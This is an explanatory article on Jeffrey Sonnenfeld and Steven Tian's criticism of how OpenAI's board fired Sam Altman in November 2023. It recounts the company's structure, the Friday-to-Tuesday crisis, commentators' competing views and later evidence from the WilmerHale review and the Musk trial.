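# Jeffrey Sonnenfeld on the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023

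## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023?

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld is a professor of management at Yale who studies chief executives and boards. In op-eds and interviews, some with his colleague Steven Tian, he argued that OpenAI's directors failed at basic governance when they fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. He and Tian said that the directors had communicated badly, had not consulted the people their decision affected and lacked experience.

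OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI to a mass audience after its release in late 2022. Its directors fired Altman on a Friday. By the following Tuesday night, they had agreed to take him back, and most had agreed to leave the board. The episode is hard to follow without knowing the company's legal structure, which gave directors far more freedom and investors far less say than they would have at an ordinary company.

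### A charity in control of a company

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a charity. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. Backers pledged $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the first few years, according to BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. But computing power cost far more than they had planned for, and OpenAI says it received only about $130 million of the pledge, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*.

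In 2019 the charity therefore created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap went to the charity. The charity's directors, the nonprofit board, controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest at any one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

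Aestas, LLC (2023), one of the entities in the OpenAI group, gave the same warning four years later. The company agreement it adopted that April begins with a notice that the company "may never make a profit" and is under no obligation to do so.

By then Microsoft was by far the largest backer, having pledged as much as $13 billion. The law-blog essay *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* traces its stake through a chain of entities. The charity governed a limited partnership, which was the majority owner of a limited liability company, and Microsoft owned a minority share of that company. Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit board, and venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global had no say in the company's decisions either.

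OpenAI's investors could not vote out its directors, as shareholders in an ordinary company can. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty, to the organisation they serve, but OpenAI's directors served a charity whose "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," according to its charter. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school said that the board "can essentially take decisions unilaterally" (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*).

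The charity's bylaws, which date from January 2016, let a majority of the directors add or remove board members in writing, without prior warning or a formal meeting. In practice, the directors chose one another. They were also responsible for deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI. A good deal of money depended on that decision because Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point, as The Economist explained.

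Brenner pointed out a limit to all this during the crisis. Investors had little formal say in governance, she told Confino, but "they have a lot to say because they provide the capital." Microsoft also supplied the computing that OpenAI's models ran on.

OpenAI has since replaced the arrangement under terms it announced in October 2025 and describes in *Our structure*. Investors now hold conventional shares, with no cap on returns, in a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue its stated mission. The charity still controls the company.

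### The six directors

On the morning of 17 November 2023, three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI. Altman was chief executive, Brockman was president and chairman of the board, and Sutskever was chief scientist. Sutskever had come from Google, where he worked on AI research, and in 2023 he was co-leading a project on keeping very powerful future AI systems from harming people.

The other three were independent directors, meaning they were not employees. Fox Business' *Meet the OpenAI board members that ousted Sam Altman* gives their backgrounds. Adam D'Angelo was chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, which he co-founded in 2009 after serving as chief technology officer of Facebook. Tasha McCauley, an engineer with a master's degree in robotics, ran GeoSim Systems, which builds 3D models of cities; Axios instead described her as a scientist at the RAND Corporation,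 a research institute. She and D'Angelo had been on the board since 2018. Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre, and had earlier worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She joined the board in late 2021, and Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, infers that she took the seat of Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive.

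Neither the independent directors nor Altman owned equity in OpenAI. Altman had chosen not to take any, which is unusual for the head of a start-up.

The board shrank from nine directors to six during 2023, according to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023). Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, announced his exit in March, citing the appearance of a conflict with Inflection AI, a chatbot company he had helped to found. But Semafor's sources said that Altman had insisted he leave and that Hoffman was unhappy about it. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, left the same month. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas, left when he entered the presidential race. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023) counted him as the third director to leave that year. The Economist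 dated the fall to six a year earlier, but Bloomberg Law reported Hurd's departure as news in July 2023, so the later date must be right.

Nobody filled the three seats, although several people told Semafor that Altman had been trying to add directors in the months before the board fired him. The vacancies lowered the number of votes needed for a majority from five of nine to four of six. The three independent directors still needed one of the three insiders to remove Altman, and Sutskever joined them.

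### From Friday to Tuesday

Most of what the public learned about the firing itself came from an account Brockman posted on X that evening, which Altman reposted. Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023) printed the text in full. On the night of Thursday 16 November, Brockman wrote, Sutskever texted Altman asking to talk at noon the next day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, learned that night that Altman would be fired. Altman had spent part of Thursday at a summit of Asia-Pacific business leaders in San Francisco.

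At noon on Friday, Altman joined a video call with the whole board except its chairman, Brockman. Sutskever told Altman that he was fired and that the news would go out very soon. At 12:19, Sutskever texted Brockman to ask for a quick call, and four minutes later he sent a link. On the call, Brockman was told that the directors were removing him from the board too, but that he was "vital to the company" and would keep his job.

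OpenAI (2023) announced at about the same time that, after "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," and that this hindered its ability to do its work. The board no longer had confidence in him. Murati immediately became interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent one. The announcement also said that a majority of the board was independent. That was true of the four remaining directors, three of whom were outsiders, but not of the six who had been on the board that morning.

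Microsoft had almost no notice of Altman's firing and no real chance to object. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the company found out about a minute before the public did, but The Economist reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard a few minutes before Altman. Microsoft issued a short statement saying it remained committed to Murati and her team.

Brockman resigned that day, writing to staff, "Based on today's news, i quit" (quoted in O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*). OpenAI declined to answer when reporters asked what Altman had been less than candid about.

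The board gave no fuller explanation in the days that followed. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the firing was not a response to "malfeasance" or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Press reports, however, suggested that safety was a factor. The New York Times reported that Sutskever thought Altman was bringing products to market too fast, with too little thought for the risks. The Economist, writing after the staff revolt had begun, still called the directors' reasons "murky." The directors had given no example of Altman's alleged lack of candour, so nobody outside the company could check the charge that week.

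By Saturday evening OpenAI's executives were negotiating Altman's return and the board's resignation. On Sunday he came back to headquarters for talks. Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, wanted to rehire him and Brockman. The directors refused. That night they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

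Within hours, around midnight in California, Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman "to lead a new advanced AI research team" (quoted in Robison 2023). Microsoft also promised to hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. Anyone at OpenAI who resigned in protest would now have a job to go to, with the same boss and at the firm that already supplied OpenAI's computing.

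The staff letter to the directors appeared on Monday 20 November. Its signatories wrote that the way the board had fired Altman and removed Brockman "has undermined our mission and our company." They also wrote that the directors did "not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" (Fortune, 2023), and they objected to the replacement of Murati after two days. According to the text of the letter in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, the board had told the company's leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission," though this is the staff's account of a private conversation.

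The signatories demanded that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, that every current director then resign, and that Altman and Brockman return. They suggested Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as one of the two new directors. They said they might leave for Microsoft, and would do so "imminently" unless these demands were met.

More than 500 people had signed when the letter first became public. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees, or 97 per cent, had signed, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Other outlets reported slightly different totals, all well over nine-tenths of the staff.

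Sutskever was one of the signatories. Early that morning he had posted, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." The Irish Times reported that staff had pressed him hard over the weekend to change sides. He kept his seat on the board. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held out, and because they still had a majority, with three of the four votes, the bylaws did not require them to give way.

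The directors came under pressure from people who had no formal power over them under the bylaws. Some of OpenAI's venture capital backers were exploring legal action to reverse the firing. Thrive Capital, another investor, led an effort to get Altman reinstated, and Vinod Khosla, an early backer, called on Shear to quit. Customers began to sound out rival AI companies. Marc Benioff of Salesforce publicly offered to match the salaries of OpenAI researchers who sent him their CVs. Nadella told interviewers that "surprises are bad", that he wanted changes to OpenAI's governance, and that he would back Altman whether Altman worked at OpenAI or at Microsoft.

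Late on Monday, Anna Makanju, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote to staff that "intense discussions" were under way and would resume in the morning. The talks lasted all of Tuesday. Just after ten that night, OpenAI announced a "deal in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board, according to the timeline in Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023). Most people read about it the next day, Wednesday 22 November.

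The new board had three members. Taylor, who became chair, and Larry Summers, an economist and former US Treasury secretary, were newcomers. The third, D'Angelo, was the only one of the four directors behind the firing to keep a seat. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board, though Sutskever remained an employee. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. The board no longer had any women (Fortune, 2023).

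OpenAI confirmed the terms on 29 November, in messages to staff from Altman and Taylor. Altman wrote that the company had lost no employees or customers. Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Taylor promised more directors, changes to the governance structure and an independent review of the firing. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale for the review.

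## How did other commentators read the same events?

Several commentators who thought Altman might have deserved to be fired still criticized how the board did it, much as Sonnenfeld and Tian had. Others defended the directors, and some were less concerned with the directors' mistakes than with who had beaten them.

### A bad process, whatever the reasons

On Monday 20 November, as the staff revolt spread, MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, asked governance specialists what had gone wrong. She took no side on whether Altman deserved to go, because outsiders had too little information to argue either case. The five missteps she listed were an odd structure, a small and inexperienced board, a chairman who took no part in the decision, a Friday-afternoon announcement and a failure to warn investors.

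Laurie Yoler, a venture capitalist who has sat on more than 25 Silicon Valley boards, wanted a larger board whose members had dealt with big partners, employee disputes, conflicts of interest and the relationship between a board and its chief executive. OpenAI's directors had to handle most of these in one weekend. She did not insist on directors who knew AI, since they may be impossible to find in a field this new. Sonnenfeld and Tian also called the board inexperienced. D'Angelo ran Quora, so the board had someone who knew how to manage a technology company, but Yoler was asking for people who had been through boardroom trouble before.

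Evan Epstein, who directs a business law centre at UC Law San Francisco, could hardly believe that Brockman, the chairman, had not known of the plan to fire Altman. Keeping him out broke with custom, since a chair normally calls the meetings. But Brockman was a close ally of Altman, so telling him would probably have alerted Altman, and the bylaws did not require a meeting.

Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, objected to the Friday announcement because it left no time for conversations that might have reassured employees. She said the directors may have been right to fire Altman. Her larger criticism was that by doing it badly, they risked giving up control over the direction of AI and so endangered the mission they were trying to protect.

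In his CNN article *How OpenAI so royally screwed up the Sam Altman firing*, Goldman also distinguished the decision from its execution. He argued that firing Altman may have been logical if the directors feared he was moving dangerously fast, but that doing it abruptly and without warning OpenAI's partners was not. He thought the board should have involved Microsoft, told employees and worked out a dignified exit with Altman.

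Goldman assumed that a board's first obligation is to its shareholders, and he called Microsoft the most important of them. That is wrong for OpenAI, because a charity has no shareholders and Microsoft's stake was in the subsidiary. His practical advice still holds, because a charity's board also has reason not to anger the company that supplies its computing. His suggestion that the firing was logical is weaker, because it assumes that safety was the reason. Lightcap had told staff otherwise. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that Shear, after taking over as chief executive, wrote that the board "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety".

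Vinod Khosla, who had money at stake as OpenAI's first venture investor, blamed the directors. In Khosla Ventures' *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he dismissed Toner's job title as "fancy" and accused the board of misapplying effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donated money and time can do the most good. Writers for INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's publication, criticized the board more mildly. They agreed that it had limited experience and too few senior corporate figures to manage Microsoft, but resisted blaming it for the whole crisis.

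Board advisers interviewed by Fortune (2023) a week after the deal thought the new board still needed more expertise. Greg Lau of RSR Partners expected Summers and Taylor to bring "a sense of order" but wanted people who understood AI, as Sutskever and Toner, who had just left, did. Patricia Lenkov, who runs an executive search firm, also wanted legal, cybersecurity and governance expertise.

### In defence of the decision

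Ann Skeet, who works on leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, defended the board's decision in *OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice* (2023). She wrote that a nonprofit's directors have a special duty to see that it carries out its mission, and have cause to act if they believe the chief executive is failing to do that. OpenAI's founders had designed the board "to remove profit interests from the equation." The mission might require slower progress, even if that disappointed investors.

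Skeet's evidence against Altman was circumstantial. Days before the firing, he told the podcast *Hard Fork* that AGI was a "ridiculous and meaningless term", although OpenAI's whole mission is based on AGI. He was also working on two other companies, which suggested to Skeet that OpenAI was not his absolute priority. Neither point shows that he misled the board, and she acknowledged that outsiders did not know what the directors meant by a lack of candour. She makes a good case that the board had the right to fire Altman, but a weaker one that it should have done so.

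Skeet also agreed with the critics that directors must manage a nonprofit's assets prudently, and that OpenAI could neither do research nor release products if most of its staff left or its money ran out. She faulted one director, Toner, over a paper that seemed to criticise OpenAI's approach to safety and praise a competitor's. Skeet thought this breached the duty of loyalty, and that a director who felt strongly about writing such a paper should have resigned first.

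Casey Newton gave a mixed assessment in Platformer. Less than two months before the firing, he had asked Toner on stage whether she would really stop OpenAI's work if necessary, and she had avoided the question. He wrote that the board's job was "explicitly to ignore any concerns about money" in favour of safe development. He also saw an obvious conflict in Altman's reported effort to raise billions for a new AI chip company, which could speed up the technology that OpenAI existed to develop carefully.

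Newton wrote that the directors had failed entirely as stewards of the institution, though he thought history might judge them good stewards of the mission. He doubted they could have won a fight with such a popular chief executive, even if they had communicated well. If he was right, the board's real error was starting a fight it could not win, and the better communication that Sonnenfeld and Tian wanted would not have saved the decision.

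### Who could overrule the board?

In the summer of 2023 Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." By Sunday 19 November, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, had come to doubt that the board could. *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman* (Mollman, 2023) reported that the effort to bring Altman back made Marcus feel sick. Marcus argued that the business was there to serve the charity, yet its employees and investors were trying to remove the charity's directors and reverse their decision. He did not claim to know whether there was "any substance at all" to the board's concerns, but he was alarmed by how easily people with money at stake could overrule it.

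Jeremy Kahn, a journalist whose analysis Marcus shared, blamed OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for most of its cash and computing. He argued that this had in effect given Microsoft control, whatever OpenAI's governing documents said, and called the structure "basically a time bomb." Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University's business school was less critical. He told MacLellan that the nonprofit structure suited OpenAI's strategy, but that the pressure to make money from the technology was perhaps too great. More experienced directors would have faced the same dependence on Microsoft, so criticizing the board's inexperience does not address that problem.

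After Altman's return, Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* described the nonprofit as "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism." "Entirely" is too strong, because a board wholly under investors' control would not have fired Altman, and Microsoft got only a non-voting observer from the talks.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, seeks to explain the outsiders' power. OpenAI had weakened its shareholders, the usual threat to a company's social mission, but it had also given employees and Microsoft valuable stakes in its future profits. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders." They want profits as shareholders do, and they can also halt the company by walking out or cutting off its computing.

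OpenAI's employees had a lot of money to lose. A sale of their shares to Thrive Capital, which closed in February 2024, valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. After the firing, investors were backing out of such sales and considering whether to value their OpenAI shares at zero. The chapter presents this as speculation about what drove the revolt, and money may not have been the main motive. The staff also knew and liked Altman, and the board would not tell them why it had fired him.

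### A fight for control, and the power of scarce staff

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, saw the firing as part of a longer fight over who would control OpenAI. He believed Altman was trying to force Toner off the board over the paper that Skeet criticised. Mowshowitz considered the paper trivial and Altman's response to it a serious offence. He thought the directors had to either fire Altman while Sutskever was willing to help, or watch Altman finish taking over. Later, in *OpenAI #12*, he still held that Altman deserved to be fired for his conduct, and accused him of lying to directors about what their colleagues had said.

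The directors had another option. The four who voted to remove Altman could instead have filled the three empty seats with independent directors, leaving him and Brockman with two seats out of nine. That would have alerted Altman, and Sutskever, who changed sides within three days of the firing, might not have held firm through a search for new directors. But it would have put the board in a far stronger position for any later attempt to remove Altman. Mowshowitz agreed with the board's critics about communication, and he thought the directors had completely failed to explain themselves.

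Ram Charan, who advises companies and their boards, was more interested in the staff. In *The Real Lessons of OpenAI Are About Talent*, he wrote that, for the first time he could recall, employees with rare skills had claimed power over the board of a multi-billion-dollar organisation and won. OpenAI had no factories or shops, and most of its value lay in people who could leave and start a competitor. He expected other companies to face the same threat, and considered non-compete agreements, which stop people from joining rivals, a stopgap.

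Charan did not excuse the directors. He advised boards to settle disputes with key people early and to avoid surprising or embarrassing anyone, which is consistent with Sonnenfeld and Tian's complaint that the board did not consult the people its decision affected. He said less about Microsoft's job offer, which gave the employees more leverage.

Commentators disagree on whom the board served, where the fault lay and what should change. The entries below for Sonnenfeld and Tian are inferred from the charges they made.

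| | Whom the board served | Where the fault lay | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnenfeld and Tian | The organisation, with a hearing for stakeholders | The directors | More experienced directors who consult |
| MacLellan's experts | The mission | The directors; opinions differed on the structure | A larger board with broader experience |
| Goldman | Shareholders first | The manner of the firing, made worse by the structure | Involve Microsoft, tell staff, plan the exit |
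| Skeet | The mission | Altman's divided attention and a dysfunctional board | A chief executive who puts OpenAI first |
| Marcus, in Mollman | Humanity | The power of investors and staff over the board | No specific remedy |
| Mowshowitz | The mission | Altman's conduct | A board strong enough to check Altman |
| Charan | Not discussed | The directors' judgement | Humbler boards that settle disputes early |

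### Did the board have to consult Microsoft?

If the directors served a mission and not investors, their silence towards Microsoft may not have been a failure. Their legal position was strong because, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, usually only a nonprofit's own directors or the state attorney general can sue to enforce the board's duties.

Two lawyers, Michael Peregrine and Robert Louthian, and Charles Elson, a retired professor of corporate governance, set out the board's authority in *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. They wrote that a chief executive is the board's delegate, that the board must monitor even a very valuable chief executive's performance, and that serious concerns about candour could be grounds for dismissal. None of this gives an investor a say. They also suspected that several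 of the groups involved had never fully understood how much authority the structure gave the nonprofit board.

Ram Mohan, in *OpenAI storm*, a column for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, thought the mistake was keeping Microsoft off the board. He argued that a nonprofit still needs money, and that the main investor is accountable for results in a way that directors with no stake are not. He gave the example of India's state-owned companies, which need government representatives on their boards for the same reason. He did not blame the board's size, and he did not accept that mixing a charity with a business had doomed OpenAI, since corporate boards routinely balance several objectives. He credited the four directors with "courage uncommon in the boardroom", but thought they should have consulted Microsoft first because their decision might have closed OpenAI. Karen Brenner likewise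 told Confino that it was unusual for people who provide so much capital to have no say in how a company uses it.

A Microsoft seat on OpenAI's board might have changed less than Ram Mohan supposed. OpenAI's conflict-of-interest rule might have let a Microsoft director discuss Altman's future but not vote on it. The four directors against Altman also had a reason to keep their plans secret before the vote, because a Microsoft director could have warned him and he needed to win back only one of them to keep his job.

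But a board with no duty to consult may still need allies if its decision is to last. Four votes were enough to remove Altman, but keeping him out would also have required employees to work for his successor and Microsoft to keep providing computing. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without Microsoft's servers. Sundberg (2024), in *Altman, Musk, and the dangers of superstar CEOs*, concluded that a board should not fire a chief executive unless it is sure the dismissal will last.

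This argument for seeking support follows from OpenAI's mission, even if the board owed no duty to investors. If the staff had left for Microsoft, much of OpenAI's work would have moved from a company controlled by a charity to one that answers to shareholders. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told Confino that the board had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter."

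According to Newcomer's *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time*, the heads of Airbnb and Coinbase offered Altman their support over the weekend, dozens of people visited his house, and the investor Ron Conway compared the firing to Apple's removal of Steve Jobs in 1985. The directors had not secured the support of Murati, their interim chief executive. Ram Mohan believed the board had given little thought to succession, and the scramble to replace Murati supports his view. That scramble is better evidence of poor preparation than the minute's notice to Microsoft, because the directors could have found a committed successor without giving any investor a say.

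The directors could also have explained their reasons to Microsoft and the staff after the vote. Unlike consulting Microsoft beforehand, this would not have given the company a chance to block a decision that OpenAI's structure reserved for the board. Newton thought the directors would have lost anyway, and giving details might have exposed them to legal risk. Still, by saying so little, they asked employees to give up a leader they liked because of one unexplained accusation.

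Peregrine, Louthian and Elson thought boards should have the courage to reverse decisions that rested on bad information, but that reversing one mainly because of outside pressure almost always damages a board's credibility. They also worried that the OpenAI board's defeat could embolden employees elsewhere to defy their boards, which they compared to "informal unionization."

Better directors solve only part of the problem if a board needs Microsoft's goodwill before it can act against Microsoft's interests. Ram Mohan concluded that AGI may be too important to leave to corporate boards and called for regulation and state funding. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers tying employees' share awards to safety goals, but warns that safety is hard to measure and that some dangers may appear only years after the shares have paid out. A commentary in Fortune (2026) proposed that courts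 should scrutinise major decisions about AI as they already do the firing of a chief executive, by examining whether the board took its job seriously. Under that test, a judge might have accepted that OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the mission in 2023, but still asked why they had prepared so little for the aftermath of the firing.

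## Does the later record bear out Sonnenfeld and Tian's charges?

Sonnenfeld and Tian accused the directors of communicating badly, failing to consult the people their decision affected, and lacking experience. Outsiders could check little of this in November 2023. Since then, a law firm has investigated the firing, one of the directors has explained it in public, and several of those involved have testified under oath.

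### Consultation

A special committee of OpenAI's new board hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, 17 days after the deal that brought Altman back. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published the committee's summary of the findings. It did not publish the report itself, as OODA Loop (2024) pointed out.

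WilmerHale found that the old board had acted "on an abridged timeframe, without advance notice to key stakeholders," and without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to address its concerns. It also found that the directors had expected his removal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI.

This confirms that the directors did not consult. Their failure to hear Altman is harder to excuse than their silence towards Microsoft, because even a board that owes investors nothing needs to get its facts right, and the person it accuses can often help with that.

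The lawyers also concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." Conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring it, and WilmerHale left that choice to the board. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, therefore goes too far in treating this as a finding that the directors should not have fired him. Bret Taylor, the new chair, said the review had also concluded that the old directors acted in good faith.

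The committee that commissioned the review was hardly neutral. It belonged to a board that took office under the deal to rehire Altman, and a finding that he should be removed would have put that deal in doubt. But the board still included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman and so had an interest in defending the old directors.

The Information mocked the inquiry, saying that anyone who had read the news in November could have reached the same conclusions. The complaint is fair about the cause of the breakdown, because the summary gives no example of what destroyed the directors' trust. It is less fair about safety, because WilmerHale ruled out both product safety and the pace of development as reasons for the firing, contrary to some press reports in 2023.

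Helen Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the directors had spent more than a month discussing whether to fire Altman. They told almost nobody except their lawyers, she said, because they expected him to do everything he could to undermine them if he got any hint of the discussions.

She said that after the paper Skeet criticised came out in October 2023, Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). If she is right, the directors had good reason to think he would use any warning to change the board before it could vote.

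So the directors chose not to consult. But Toner's account also makes their lack of preparation look worse, because they had a month to draft an explanation for staff and Microsoft. They may have deliberated for weeks and still rushed the firing itself, which would reconcile her account with the "abridged timeframe" that WilmerHale described.

### Communication

The directors had many more complaints about Altman than they made public when they fired him. Toner told the podcast that for years he had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and, in some cases, lied outright. She said that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.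 In October 2023, she said, two executives came to the board with documents and screenshots and said he was the wrong person to lead OpenAI to AGI.

According to Toner, Altman could always find an innocent explanation for any single incident, but the accumulation of incidents persuaded all four directors that they could no longer believe him. That is a reasonable ground for firing a chief executive, but it is hard to explain in a press release. Her point about safety processes is also compatible with WilmerHale's finding, because a board can object to what its chief executive tells it about safety checks without believing that the products are unsafe.

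OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment. Taylor said elsewhere that he was disappointed Toner kept returning to the subject, and cited WilmerHale's conclusions, but he did not dispute her examples. The lawyers had found that the board's public statement of 17 November accurately gave its reasons for firing Altman. The published summary leaves open whether he had been less than candid.

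Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and others provided some support for Toner. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the charity's mission to enrich insiders, according to Piedmont Exedra's summary of the case. At the trial in spring 2026, one of the directors who had voted to fire Altman gave evidence suggesting that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission.

According to TechEconomy, Shivon Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the board had felt "extreme concern" about the release and that directors had not been properly informed about it. Her account is first-hand, but she had also worked for Musk as a Neuralink executive.

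Murati gave a more specific example in a video deposition that the court heard in May. Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Her testimony covers one incident, and it concerns what Altman told an executive, not the board. But it is sworn evidence of the kind of conduct Toner described, and it comes from someone who had wanted him to stay.

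The directors also had written allegations. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever, that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz obtained. Farrow and Marantz reported that Sutskever sent his final memos to the other directors as disappearing messages so that nobody else would see them. One memo began with a list of Altman's alleged habits, starting with "Lying."

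The board may have said so little partly because it feared exposing Sutskever. But the directors knew about the ChatGPT launch and the Startup Fund without his memos, so that fear cannot explain why they gave the staff no examples at all.

Former employees had a financial reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel the vested shares of people who criticised the company after leaving. Their lack of public complaints in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that they were content with Altman. The terms became public only in May 2024, when Vox reported them. Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares.

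Murati's role in the crisis is the strongest evidence that the board communicated poorly. Fortune (2025), citing Karen Hao's reporting for The Atlantic, wrote that in 2023 Murati had told staff that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI." Yet as interim chief executive she tried to bring Altman back. She testified that she had pressed the directors for clearer reasons and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart." If the directors could not persuade a senior colleague who already shared some of their doubts, they had little hope of persuading the other 700 or so employees who signed the letter.

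Toner was less generous about Murati. She said in a deposition, in effect, that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind was blowing without realising that she was the one who would decide it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg story. If Toner is right, a firm commitment from Murati might have kept much of the staff in place, which makes the board's failure to obtain one before announcing her appointment even more serious.

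In the Bloomberg story, which covered a San Francisco conference in June 2026, Murati said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not moved quickly to get Altman reinstated. The staff letter and Microsoft's job offer make this plausible, but she was also defending her own conduct. Her claim does not show that the directors were wrong about Altman, because the danger she described came from the reaction to the firing, which the board's silence had helped to provoke. In the same appearance, she argued that AI has too few structural checks, according to Dina (2026), in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*.

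The trial did not settle any of this, and no court has ruled on whether Altman misled his directors. After deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had filed his claims too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. In Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026), Tufts professor Alnoor Ebrahim says the decision left the governance questions unanswered.

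### Experience

Sutskever, one of the four directors, has agreed with the critics on this charge. Under oath in the Musk case in October 2025, he said that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced in board matters. He had regretted his vote within three days, so he had a motive to find fault with the process, but unlike the outside critics, he took part in it.

In other testimony at the trial, witnesses said the board had followed bad legal advice, but the specialists interviewed in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause. The two explanations overlap. A lawyer can tell directors whether they are entitled to fire a chief executive, but the directors have to judge how the staff will react, and people who have been through a contested dismissal should be better at that.

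CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026) offers a different explanation that puts less weight on experience. Directors who represent the public interest have no shareholders behind them, no financial leverage and no organisation of their own. A leader like Altman draws power from investors, the media and loyal employees, and a board's formal rights do little to limit that power.

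OpenAI has acted as if the critics were right about experience. In March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board, it added three directors with long corporate careers:

- Sue Desmond-Hellmann had run the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. She sat on Pfizer's board and had earlier served on those of Facebook and Procter & Gamble.
- Nicole Seligman had been general counsel of Sony and president of Sony Entertainment. She was on three other companies' boards and chaired the governance committee of one of them.
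- Fidji Simo was chief executive and chair of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, and a director of Shopify.

None of the three independent directors in 2023 had a record of board service like Seligman's or Desmond-Hellmann's. The new board also adopted governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, more committees and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline addresses a weakness of the old arrangements, under which the chief scientist had resorted to disappearing messages to report on his boss.

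The new directors have not tried to remove Altman, so it is unknown whether they would handle a dismissal better. The board's legal powers have changed less than its members' professional backgrounds. Under the restructuring of October 2025, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26 per cent of the company. Its control comes from a separate class of stock, Class N, which gives it almost complete say over who sits on the company's board and sole authority over "safety and security decisions." The foundation could therefore sell its whole 26 per cent and still choose the directors.

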